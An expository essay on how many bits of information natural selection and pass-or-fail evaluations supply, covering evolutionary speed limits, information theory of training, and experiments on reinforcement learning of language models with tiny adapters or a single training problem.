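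## How much information does natural selection gain per generation?

Biologists were calculating how many bits of information selection supplies long before anyone trained a language model on its own best outputs. In evolution, each organism is a candidate, and surviving to reproduce is the test. The generator is the *gene pool*, which is all the gene variants in a breeding population and their frequencies. It changes every generation because only the organisms that reproduce pass on their genes.

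### The first estimates

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would occur by chance, a measure close to rarity. He showed that this information accumulates in proportion to the *substitutional load*, the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one.

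The simplest case is a population whose members copy themselves. Suppose a variant starts at frequency p and has a growth advantage s. When its frequency is x, the population grows more slowly than the variant's carriers by s(1 − x), and x rises at the rate sx(1 − x). Over the whole replacement, the load adds up to

∫ s(1 − x) dt = ∫ dx/x = ln(1/p)

where x runs from p to 1. A random member of the original population carried the variant with probability p, so the replacement supplies log₂(1/p) bits. Each unit of load therefore provides 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits, however large the advantage is.

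Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, put the load at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits. He derived the load, rather than measuring it, from a hypothesis that evolution tends to minimize the total load and from an assumed rate of one gene replacement per 300 generations. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, which implies roughly one generation a year.

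*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to Worden's 1995 paper of the same name, restates a limit based on family size. If each pair has b offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(b/2) bits per generation in the long run. The limit is therefore about 1 bit with four offspring per pair and 3 bits with sixteen. Worden counts only information expressed in observable traits. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed, or when the spread of its body weights halves.

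Without sex or mutation, the limit is easy to prove. Two of every b offspring survive, so no variant can become more than b/2 times as common in one generation, just as best-of-8 can't make a design more than eight times as likely. Most of the 1995 paper extends the limit to sexual reproduction, and Worden concedes that this part isn't rigorous. He expects that the human brain gained less than one bit per generation. At 20 years a generation, that would allow under 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, of new brain design in the past two million years.

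### MacKay's model

In 1999 MacKay got a very different answer from a model in which a genome is a string of G binary digits, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the fitter half survives. In this model, the population gains up to about one bit per generation if children differ from their parents only by mutation. If children mix the genes of two parents, which biologists call *recombination*, the gain can be on the order of √G bits.

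We can derive both results by treating fitness as normally distributed. Keeping the fitter half then raises mean fitness by 0.80 standard deviations and leaves 36% of the variance.

Without recombination, all new variety comes from mutation. If each child has μ mutations on average, they add about μ to the variance in every generation. Selection removes 64% of the total, so the variance before selection settles at about 1.57μ, and selection raises the mean by 0.80√(1.57μ) ≈ √μ digits. Mutations also do damage. If a share f of the digits is good, each random flip loses 2f − 1 good digits on average, which leaves a net gain of

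√μ − (2f − 1)μ

When three-quarters of the digits are good, the best mutation rate is one per child, and the gain is about half a digit per generation.

With recombination, each child takes every digit at random from one parent or the other. Complete shuffling would give fitness a variance of Gf(1 − f). One round of mixing gives the children half of that plus half of their parents' variance. The variance V before selection therefore settles where

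V = ½Gf(1 − f) + ½(0.36V)

This gives V ≈ 0.61Gf(1 − f) and a gain of 0.80√V ≈ 0.62√(Gf(1 − f)) digits per generation. For 10,000 digits of which three-quarters are good, the gain is about 27 digits per generation.

These gains are counted in good digits, so they measure the increase in score. A genome with a share f of good digits has a rarity of about G[1 − h(f)] bits, where h(f) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability f. At f = 0.75, each further good digit adds about 1.6 bits of rarity.

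| Genome of 10,000 digits | Mutation only | With recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Good digits gained per generation, at 75% good | about 0.5 | about 27 |
| Rarity gained per generation, at 75% good | about 0.8 bits | about 43 bits |
| Generations from random to 99% good | at least 9,200 | about 220 |

The recombination column assumes a population large enough not to lose good digits by chance. Score gain and rarity differ most at the start. Selection among random genomes raises the mean by 40 good digits in one generation but supplies only one bit, because half of all random genomes score at least as high as the worst survivor.

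### Survivors and genomes

Both populations go through the same survival tests, so the difference must come from what happens to the results. If nobody died in the population without recombination, each founder would have 2ᵀ descendants after T generations. The actual population is one in 2ᵀ of these, so selection can make any kind of genome at most 2ᵀ times as common as mutation alone would. Selection therefore gains at most one bit per generation, which gives the 9,200 generations in the table.

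This argument fails when organisms have two parents. Without recombination, an organism has one ancestor in each generation, so its genome reflects one passed test per generation. An organism produced by recombination can have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, all of which passed their own tests. Recombination can bring good digits from different families together in the same genome. Without it, those families compete, and when one takes over, the other's good digits disappear.

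The list of survivors contains far more information than a genome gains, with or without recombination. If 1,000 of 2,000 children survive, the list can supply up to 1,994 bits, and doubling the population roughly doubles this figure. A biologist who could read the list and every genome on it might learn about thousands of genes at once. But without recombination, a child inherits from only one survivor, so its genome still gains at most one bit. Recombination raises this to about 43 bits in the example, or 2% of the list's capacity.

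Worden dismisses MacKay's result because he thinks adding up the effects of genes is absurd. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and a chain of reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, so he argues that fitness is at least a product of many factors. This is a fair criticism of the model's biology, but multiplying the effects wouldn't by itself prevent fast gains. When the fitter half survives, only the ranking matters, and taking logarithms turns a product of positive factors into a sum with the same ranking. The fast gains disappear if a single wrong digit is fatal, as in the earlier search for one exact string. Real genomes probably include both cases, since genetic surveys have found many traits that depend on a large number of genes with small effects.

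Worden also objects that MacKay's information is undefined, because only somebody who already knew which digits were good could count it.

### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) avoid this problem in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* by defining information as the KL divergence between the distributions of possible evolutionary outcomes with and without selection. A DNA site contains 2 bits if selection always produces the same letter there and all four letters would otherwise be equally likely. The definition applies to the whole population's genetic composition, to a genome drawn from it, and to an organism's traits. The traits can't contain more information than the genome, nor the genome more than the population.

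They proved that the population's information grows in each generation by at most

kNC, where C = Σ x w log₂ w

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. The sum runs over all genotypes, where x is each genotype's frequency and w is its fitness relative to the average. C measures how unequal the organisms' chances of reproducing are. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is 1 bit. A sexual population of 1,000 could then gain up to 2,000 bits per generation.

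The earlier limits were derived as if a whole generation were one test. Hledík and colleagues point out that in artificial selection and genetic algorithms, the population size is the number of fitness evaluations. Their limit is proportional to that number, so the cap on information per test still applies to evolution.

A population comes close to the limit only when selection is weak. Suppose one organism in 100 carries a new variant. By chance alone, the variant would eventually take over 1% of the time. If only its carrier is allowed to reproduce, the variant takes over at once, which supplies log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6 bits in that generation, so selection gains one bit per unit of C. If the variant instead has a slight advantage, so that takeover is only a little more likely, selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit of C. Strong selection is less efficient because much of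 it only makes the takeover faster. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, whose calculations left out chance, arrived at much stricter limits.

With a population of 10,000 and C of only 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate could specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed.

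### Keeping information despite mutation

Selection also has to remove harmful copying errors, which might limit the total information in a genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate this limit for mammals. He assumed that selection supplies about one bit per generation and that each DNA letter has a 10⁻⁸ chance of a copying error. He also used the principle of "one mutation, one death", which holds that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, because milder ones spread further before they are eliminated. He concluded that selection could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful letters (25 megabytes), or about 3% of the human genome. Nearly all the rest would have to be junk.

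His own simulation didn't confirm the calculation. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. A summary on the forum LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if every mutation has to be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the organisms that die tend to have more of them. Suppose organisms carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The half with the fewest mutations carry about 92 on average, so removing the other half lowers the average by about eight.

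More generally, selection on G meaningful letters can remove at most about √G mutations per genome in each generation, while copying adds mG, where m is the error rate per letter. The two can balance until G reaches about 1/m². For m = 10⁻⁸, that is 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times more than the human genome contains. This assumes that mating is random and that the least fit half always dies. It means this argument can't rule out that the genome contains more than 25 megabytes of information, but it doesn't show that the genome does.

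The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. He described a program in which many bits arise at random, others follow from earlier ones, and the programmer can choose only K of them. All of the program's bits may still be useful. Yudkowsky agreed that a copied gene can take on a new function, so the amount of useful DNA can grow faster than one bit per generation. But he replied that selection must still protect every useful letter from copying errors, wherever it came from.

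Hledík and colleagues found that selection can maintain information at a low C when it acts weakly on many genes. They simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, where the better variant at each site raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits at an average C of 0.0012 bits per generation. Their formula for strong selection gives fewer than 2 bits for the same C. In the simulation, the better variant was present at a given site only about two-thirds of the time, but these small biases added up across the 1,000 sites. They give no general limit on how much information selection can maintain for a given C.

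### Gene pools and trained generators

With free recombination, a gene pool resembles the generator in the previous section that learned a separate frequency for each digit. The gene pool contains no model of why a variant did well. A gene that helps a plant survive drought becomes more common, but this doesn't make other, untested drought-resistance genes more likely to appear.

A trained generator may be able to make that kind of inference. Suppose the good value of all 10,000 digits in MacKay's model were 1. The gene pool would still take about 220 generations to reach 99%, the same as if the good values followed no pattern. A generator that inferred the pattern from a few hundred digits could fill in the rest immediately. Without a pattern, pass-or-fail tests would have to supply all 10,000 bits.

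The limit of one bit per generation therefore applies to trained generators that only copy winners more often, but not to trained generators in general. In exact distillation, for example, each round of best-of-4 adds at most 2 bits. The cap on information per test still applies to trained generators, as does the advantage of combining what different winners got right. A trained generator can also learn from failures, whereas an organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to the gene pool.

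Models also differ from species in how they retain information. Developers can copy a model's weights without errors, so they don't need new tests just to preserve what it has learned. Further training can damage old skills, but developers can go back to a saved copy, whereas a species that has lost a gene usually has to evolve it again.

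## Does training add optimization or only redistribute it?

Retraining a generator on a few winning designs can improve thousands of designs that nobody has tested. If the tests supplied only a few bits, then training either spreads those bits over more designs or adds optimization of its own.

### The ceiling on what the weights can learn

The data processing inequality, as explained earlier, limits what retraining can teach a generator about the world. The unknown facts Θ affect the record of test results R, the experimenter uses the record to select training data D, and training turns the data into new weights W. If each stage depends on the facts only through the one before it, then, given the starting generator G,

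I(Θ;W|G) ≤ I(Θ;D|G) ≤ I(Θ;R|G)

Information lost at one stage can't be recovered at a later one. If the experimenter trains only on the winner of best-of-8, training for longer or using a larger model won't recover the ranking of the other seven samples.

The ceiling applies only to new information about the world. It doesn't count information already in the starting generator, and it doesn't limit how much the weights change.

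The ceiling does not hold if the model gets any other information about the world. Tools and prompts are the obvious sources. In the protein experiment, for example, GPT-5 received internet access and the preprint.

The experimenter's choice of what to test can also give the learner information. Suppose one of 1,024 designs works, and an expert already knows which one and tests it first. She learns nothing new from the pass, but a generator trained on that single winner receives 10 bits, all from her choice of what to test. *Verification with Transfer* therefore counts every input that correlates with the world as information supplied to the learner, including an informed source's choice of what to reveal.

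*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) proves a version of the ceiling for the extreme case in which rewards are coin flips. If each reward is independent of the question, the answer and the training history, it carries zero bits about whether the answer was correct. Replacing the answer checker with any other would then not change the training. This holds only if every other training decision also ignores the checker, including when to stop and which run to keep. Training a model 16 times and keeping the run with the most correct answers adds up to 4 bits of information about correctness. Some language models improve even under random rewards, which is consistent with the ceiling because it limits only what they learn about the world.

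### A hundred tasks that share one convention

Suppose a generator has to write 100 programs that read dates from the same archive. The archive writes every date either day first or month first. Nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely. A program works if it uses the archive's convention.

If the generator guesses separately for each program, the chance that all 100 work is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so that outcome has a rarity of 100 bits. But running one program on the archive shows which of the two conventions is right, because the program passes exactly when its convention is right. The experimenter can then train the generator to use the right convention everywhere, so one bit of evaluation information produces 100 bits of rarity.

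Now suppose the generator guesses once and uses that guess in all 100 programs. There is then a one-half chance that all of them work, so the same outcome has a rarity of only 1 bit. The test, the trained generator and the finished programs are the same as before. In both cases, the expected number of working programs rises from 50 to 100.

There is 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the 100 programs, so counting them separately gives 100 bits. The uncertainty about all of them together is only 1 bit, because knowing any one program determines the rest. The 99-bit difference measures how strongly the tasks are linked.

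If a coin flip replaced the evaluation's result, a learner that applied it to every program would still get all 100 right half the time. So the assumption that the programs share a convention raises the chance of complete success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1/2 without any evidence, which accounts for 99 bits. The real result supplies the last bit. This agrees with the earlier rule that one bit can at most double the chance of success, because that rule compares the learner with the best strategy that has no evidence, which here is to make the same guess for every program.

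Without the assumption, a learner that treats every program as a separate problem corrects only the one it tested, and needs 100 evaluations to correct them all. Copying winners also helps little. If the generator draws sets of 100 programs and the experimenter keeps the sets whose first program works, the chance that a whole set works rises only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹.

A single result also can't show whether the assumption is true. Suppose the learner gives even odds that the programs share a convention, and otherwise expects each program's convention to be independent of the rest. The first result is equally likely either way. A later result that disagrees with the first rules out a shared convention, while each one that agrees doubles the odds in favour of it. Five results that all agree therefore make the odds 16 to 1, and eleven make them about 1,000 to 1.

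A pre-trained language model may not need such tests, because it was trained on a lot of text in which documents from the same source use the same date format. Its assumption is then based on evidence about the world, but that evidence came from pre-training, not from the evaluations.

### No free lunch

Carrying results over from one task to another may or may not help, depending on which problems are likely to occur. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning and search methods do equally well on cases outside their data (Wolpert, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020).

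The 100 programs give a simple proof for one case. Suppose either convention can be right for each program, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds. A test shows that the first program should put the day first, which leaves 2⁹⁹ worlds. Pair each one with the world in which all 99 untested programs have the opposite convention. A learner that gets k of the 99 right in one world of the pair gets 99 − k right in the other, so it averages 49.5 over the remaining worlds. This holds whether the learner puts the day first in all the untested programs, puts the month first, or flips coins.

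In this sense, generalization only redistributes success. Each gain on untested cases in one world comes with an equal loss in another. Selection still works, because the theorems concern only what the learner does with untested cases, and in any world the experimenter can keep the design that scored best in the tests.

Wolpert writes the performance of a search method as a sum over possible problems f:

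P(performance | method) = Σ P(performance | f, method) P(f)

The first factor describes how the method works, and P(f) describes the world in which someone uses it. A method does well if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. In *cross-validation*, a researcher compares several learning methods on data held back from training and uses the one that predicts the data best. It follows that using the worst predictor would work equally well, averaged over all possible worlds. Hardly any scientist would choose the worst predictor, but Wolpert points out that nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation the better choice.

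The theorems don't apply to the real world because its facts often have common causes. An archive has one date format because one office or one piece of software wrote all the dates, and plants in different greenhouses need light for the same reasons. If all 2¹⁰⁰ worlds were equally likely, a shared convention would have a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹, since just two of the worlds have one. Moving from that belief to certainty that the convention is shared takes 99 bits of KL divergence, the same 99 bits that training seemed to add.

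The learner doesn't have to be certain that the programs share a convention. If there is a 90% chance that they do, and their conventions are otherwise independent, a learner that applies the first result to the other 99 programs gets about 94 of them right on average.

Wolpert warns, however, that structure in the world doesn't by itself justify any particular method. Suppose the other 99 programs always agree with each other, but are equally likely to have the same convention as the tested program or the opposite one. Despite this structure, assuming that they share the tested program's convention gets only 49.5 of the 99 right on average. The learner needs to know whether the other programs are more likely to match the tested one or differ from it. It could try to learn this from which methods worked on past problems, but applying that record to a new problem is itself a generalization,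 so the theorems apply to it too.

Carrying results over also spreads mistakes. If the test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, a learner that applies one result to all 100 programs gets them all wrong one time in ten, while a learner that tests each program separately gets about 90 right almost every time. Both average 90, so the assumption saves 99 tests but occasionally causes complete failure. The assumption can also be wrong. If the tested program reads the only file in the archive that puts the month first, the other 99 programs all fail, whereas separate guesses would have got about half of them right.

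### Usable information

In the archive example, the learner lacks a fact about the world. In other problems it has all the facts but lacks the time to work out what follows from them. The Hex program described earlier is one example. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses another, AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by the usual definitions of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though the trained network's weights hold megabytes of information.

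Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that takes the learner's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the learner is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y without evidence, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is

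I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity equals the mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase the quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. In principle, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but someone who can't break the code can't use any of it. Decrypting the messages makes the information usable, so the quantity doesn't obey the data processing inequality.

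A smaller example is a pair of fair coin flips, where Y is whether they differ. The two flips together provide 1 bit about Y. A learner that can look at only one flip gets 0 usable bits, because either flip alone leaves the odds at 50-50. If someone compares the flips and tells the learner the answer, the learner gets the full bit.

The neural network in Yueksel's *Verification with Transfer* had to combine hints in much this way. It used 100% of the hints' information when the hidden world had 5 binary digits, 49% with 7, and 14% with 8. With 8 digits, it would have needed about 21 guesses on average to find an answer that an ideal reasoner with the same hints would find in 1.8. In a follow-up with six smaller problems, training the network four times as long let it use more of the hints' information in three of them. The hints were no more informative than before, so the improvement came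 from computation.

Mao and colleagues point out that when a mathematics question has exactly one right answer, the question already determines it. A reasoner with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty about the answer, so it would learn nothing from an automatic verdict on an attempt. The bit per attempt counted in earlier sections therefore measures the uncertainty of a learner without enough computation to work out the answer. The limit on training doesn't apply to such a learner in the same way, because the learner can also reduce its uncertainty by thinking for longer.

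Usable information can even exceed mutual information. If a learner can only assign separate odds to each of the 100 date programs, it can't express the link between them, so its surprise at the full list of right conventions is 100 bits before the test and zero after it. The single result therefore provides 100 bits of usable information, although its mutual information with the archive's convention is 1 bit. For a learner that can express the link, both figures are 1 bit. The 100-bit figure partly measures how poor the first learner's initial predictions were.

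### How much structure can computation create?

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a limited learner can take away from a set of data. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + average surprise at the data under P

with both terms in bits. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity. The surprise that remains is the *time-bounded entropy*. Random noise has low epiplexity, since a very short program predicts it as well as anything can. A simple repeating pattern also has low epiplexity. Data has high epiplexity if a longer program, which captures more of its regularities, predicts it enough better to justify the extra length.

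Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on *cellular automata*, rows of on-off cells that all update at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With one rule, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress, so the rows were effectively random to them. With a third, they kept improving as they got more computation, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. The amount of computation used to produce data therefore doesn't determine how much a learner can gain from it.

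The measurements are less secure than the definition. The simplest estimate adds up how far a model's prediction error lies above its final level over the course of training, and Finzi and colleagues say it isn't rigorous. Their more careful method takes 2 to 10 times as long. They also prove that data with high epiplexity exists, but the proof only shows that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They see far faster growth in some natural data.

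The result also depends on what the learner has at the start. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a simulator of market crises that can teach a risk model a great deal, even though the simulator's code determines every crisis. If the learner receives the code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse. But the code helps only a learner with enough time to run it. For example, a short description of AlphaZero's training is no substitute for the trained network, which took thousands of hours on specialized chips to produce.

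Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. It shows that computation can give the model a substantial amount to learn, but not how much better the model's designs will be.

### Sharpening what a model already holds

Language models can also improve by judging their own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) calls this *sharpening*. It relies on models often being better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. For example, a model can easily calculate the probability it gives to a particular answer, but finding its most probable answer can be very hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

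In the simplest version, the model samples several answers to each question, keeps the one it assigns the highest probability, and trains on the kept answers. Huang and colleagues tried the selection step on six tasks with seven models, using 50 samples per question. Selection often gave more accurate answers than the standard method of choosing the most likely token at each step. Training on the selected answers also improved performance in the cases they tested.

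Sharpening needs no outside evaluations, but it can need many samples. Huang and colleagues define the *coverage coefficient*

C = average over questions of 1/(probability of the model's likeliest answer)

If the model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100. If it gives 0.01%, C is 10,000. In the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities provably needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Training on the best of many samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples if the possible models have enough structure in common.

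Suppose the generator of the date programs puts the day first 60% of the time, choosing separately for each program, and the true chance that the archive puts the day first is also 60%. All 100 programs then work with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²³. A sharpened generator always puts the day first, which raises that probability to 60%, a gain of about 74 bits on a log scale, without any tests. In the other 40% of cases, every program fails. Further sharpening can't change that, but one test would remove the risk.

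Sharpening is also feasible here only if the generator works on one program at a time, which takes a few samples per program. If it sampled complete sets of 100 programs instead, it would need about 10²² draws to produce the most likely set once.

### Has the model learned anything new?

Neither self-play nor sharpening reveals any new fact about the world. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computation can give a learner better access to the information in its inputs, but can't give it more information about an unknown mechanism than those inputs contain. That is correct as far as facts are concerned. If AlphaZero were given a wrong rule, more self-play would make it better at the game with that rule but would never reveal the error.

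But the reply doesn't show that training adds no optimization, because a program that wins more games after self-play has improved, whether or not self-play gave it any new facts. Computation can replace evaluations to the extent that known facts already determine the answer. If a 20-digit binary string is the solution to a published equation, a computer can find it by checking all of the roughly one million candidates, without any real-world tests. If someone chose the string by flipping coins and keeps it secret, no calculation can narrow it down.

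Most physical design problems lie in between. An engineer can improve a bridge or a greenhouse schedule in simulation until the simulator's errors are as large as the remaining differences between designs. Further progress then requires real tests. A small number of evaluation bits therefore limits optimization only in the part of a problem that existing knowledge does not settle, and the size of that part varies greatly between fields.

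The table gives the answer for each quantity, with figures for the 100 date programs after one evaluation. In the third column the generator first guessed separately for each program, and in the fourth it made one guess for all of them.

| Quantity | Can training add to what the evaluations supplied? | Separate guesses | One shared guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation information | No, if nothing else about the world gets in | 1 bit | 1 bit |
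| Rarity | Yes, through assumptions that fit the world or through computation | 100 bits | 1 bit |
| Distribution shift | Yes, whether or not the change is useful | 100 bits | 1 bit |
| Score gain | Yes, in a world with suitable structure or through computation; on untested cases, no if averaged over all possible worlds | 50 more working programs | 50 more working programs |
| Usable information | Yes, through computation | 100 bits | 1 bit |

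## How few bits have been enough in experiments?

If existing knowledge settles most of a problem, a few evaluation bits might be enough to settle the rest. Researchers can test this with language models because they can count the right-or-wrong verdicts used in training and limit how much the training changes the model. Limiting the change also limits how much the model can learn from the verdicts. If the whole change fits into 1,000 bits, the model can't have kept more than 1,000 bits of information from the verdicts, however many there were.

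### Training a few numbers instead of billions

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. The weights form large tables of numbers, and LoRA adds the product BA of two thin tables to each table W. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA then trains only 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

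According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reinforcement learning should need very little of an adapter's capacity. The argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which developers commonly use for RLVR. After each answer, such a method changes the weights by

G = S × A

Here S is the direction of change that makes the sampled answer more likely, and A (the *advantage*) is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeded the average. S depends only on the model and its own answer, so it carries no information about the unknown reward function R. Everything the update reveals about R comes through A, and therefore

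I(G; R | training so far) ≤ H(A)

If A can take B distinguishable values, this is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of answer length or model size. With right-or-wrong rewards, the limit is about one bit, the same limit Ord used in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If the model never earns any reward, A never varies and the update provides no information.

In one experiment, the lab trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. The verdicts on these attempts provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. If each problem has one right answer, the verdicts contain overlapping information, as in the earlier example with eight attempts, and the limit falls to about 5 bits per problem, or 50,000 bits in total.

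The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. The learning curves were again almost identical when the lab used a larger set of harder problems and a different model. In supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce given answers token by token, small adapters did worse than full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

These results fit the argument, but they don't measure how many bits the model absorbed. The adapter had so much spare capacity that it could have matched full training even if each attempt had supplied several bits. Capacity also wasn't the only factor, since adapters attached only to the attention layers did worse than adapters on the other layers. The lab also notes that the one-bit ceiling may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A method that learned to predict everything it observed during an attempt could gain much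 more information.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of the spare capacity from the update. Their method fixes a set of random patterns of change in advance and trains only the strength of each pattern. All layers can share the same strengths, so an update can consist of a single number. An update of 13 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

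Morris and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and worked best with at least a million. However, the supervised model had to imitate solutions it had not written. They note that the comparison might change if the model trained on its own outputs.

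The 208 bits are the size of the change that training produced. Training went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, so it used 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, or about 430 for every stored bit. The experiment shows that a 208-bit change is enough for the improvement, but not that 208 verdicts would have been enough to find it.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A second table in the paper, which uses an earlier study's figures for the untrained model, gives a starting score of 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, so the rise to 91% would be about three points instead of 15. The starting scores may differ because the two evaluations prompted the model or read its answers differently. If so, much of the 15-point gain could come from learning the expected format.

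Format is less likely to explain the whole gain on harder tests. Training 13 numbers on more difficult problems raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Some of these tests are small, though. On a competition with 30 questions, the rise from 3.3% to 16% is a change from one right answer to about five.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models had seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to perform as well, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Thinking Machines Lab had chosen Llama for its main experiments because Qwen's developers are known to have used pre-training data that improves its maths. Morris and colleagues think the knowledge may already be in the model, so that training only has to change its style, for example by making its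 answers longer. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates. All of their results are for mathematics.

### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of training problems rather than the number of trained parameters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on a single problem per run. One problem raised the model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. A question about the wind pressure on a sail also worked well.

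Training on one problem produced more than a million verdicts, because the model wrote 1,024 answers to its one question at each step for well over a thousand steps. But for the sail problem, each verdict depended only on whether an answer matched the stored solution, 12.8, so all of them together can't provide more information than that number does. The untrained model already gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its answers, so learning that this was the stored solution supplied about 4 bits. The stored solution is also inaccurate. The exact value is close to 12.70, which the untrained model gave more than half the time.

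Wang and colleagues chose the problem after a training run on all 1,209, so the choice could have added some information, but at most about 10 bits. The choice seems to have mattered little, since almost every problem they tried raised the score by at least 30 points. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward, as expected from the formula for the advantage.

Before step 100, the model had learned to solve the sail problem nearly every time, and the verdicts from then on were almost entirely predictable. Its average score on six benchmarks still rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By then its reasoning on the sail problem had turned into gibberish in several languages, although its answers to the test questions remained readable.

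Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement, and for some problems most of it, to fixing the format of the answers. They also trained the model with no outcome reward, and therefore no evaluations, using only a term that encourages it to spread its probability over more tokens. This raised the score on the 500 problems by 27.4 points, compared with the original gain of 37.6 points, from 36.0% to 73.6%.

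The result is therefore less relevant to physical experiments than it first appears. A computer can check a million attempts at a maths problem against one known answer, but in a greenhouse there is no known answer to check against, so each new design needs its own trial.

### Answers the model never guesses

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information training stores in an adapter. They trained adapters to memorize random sequences of tokens, which can't be compressed, so any improvement in predicting them must come from stored information. The adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained would hold about 26 to 44 bits, not 208. This is a rough extrapolation, because the smallest adapter Tan, Du and Feng used for this measurement had 12,000 parameters,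 and their adapters had a different design.

Tan and colleagues then trained adapters for a small Qwen model on 2,000 three-digit additions, some with supervised training and others with GRPO. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. Before this training, the model got 77% of new additions right, and both methods raised this to about 94%.

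The researchers measured memory of particular examples by how much training reduced the number of bits needed to encode their answers. A model that gives the right answer probability p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it. Training reduces this number both for the addition problems it included and for new ones. The reduction on new problems reflects general skill, so the researchers subtracted it. They also subtracted the small difference between the two reductions that remained in control adapters trained on other addition problems. Supervised training had stored roughly 193 bits about its 2,000 examples, and GRPO roughly 57.

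GRPO had received 48,000 verdicts, so it kept very little about individual examples. However, the measurement deliberately excludes whatever helps with new additions, which is the part that matters for optimization. The 57 bits are therefore not an estimate of how much the model needed to learn to improve.

In a second task, the researchers planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none of either.

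The ceiling on evaluation information explains this for the eight-digit secrets. The model never guessed one correctly, and each failure ruled out only one of roughly 90 million possibilities. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small test with 60 training runs, reports the same difference for memorizing a random number. Supervised learning needed a fixed number of episodes, while learning from right-or-wrong rewards needed more as the range of numbers grew.

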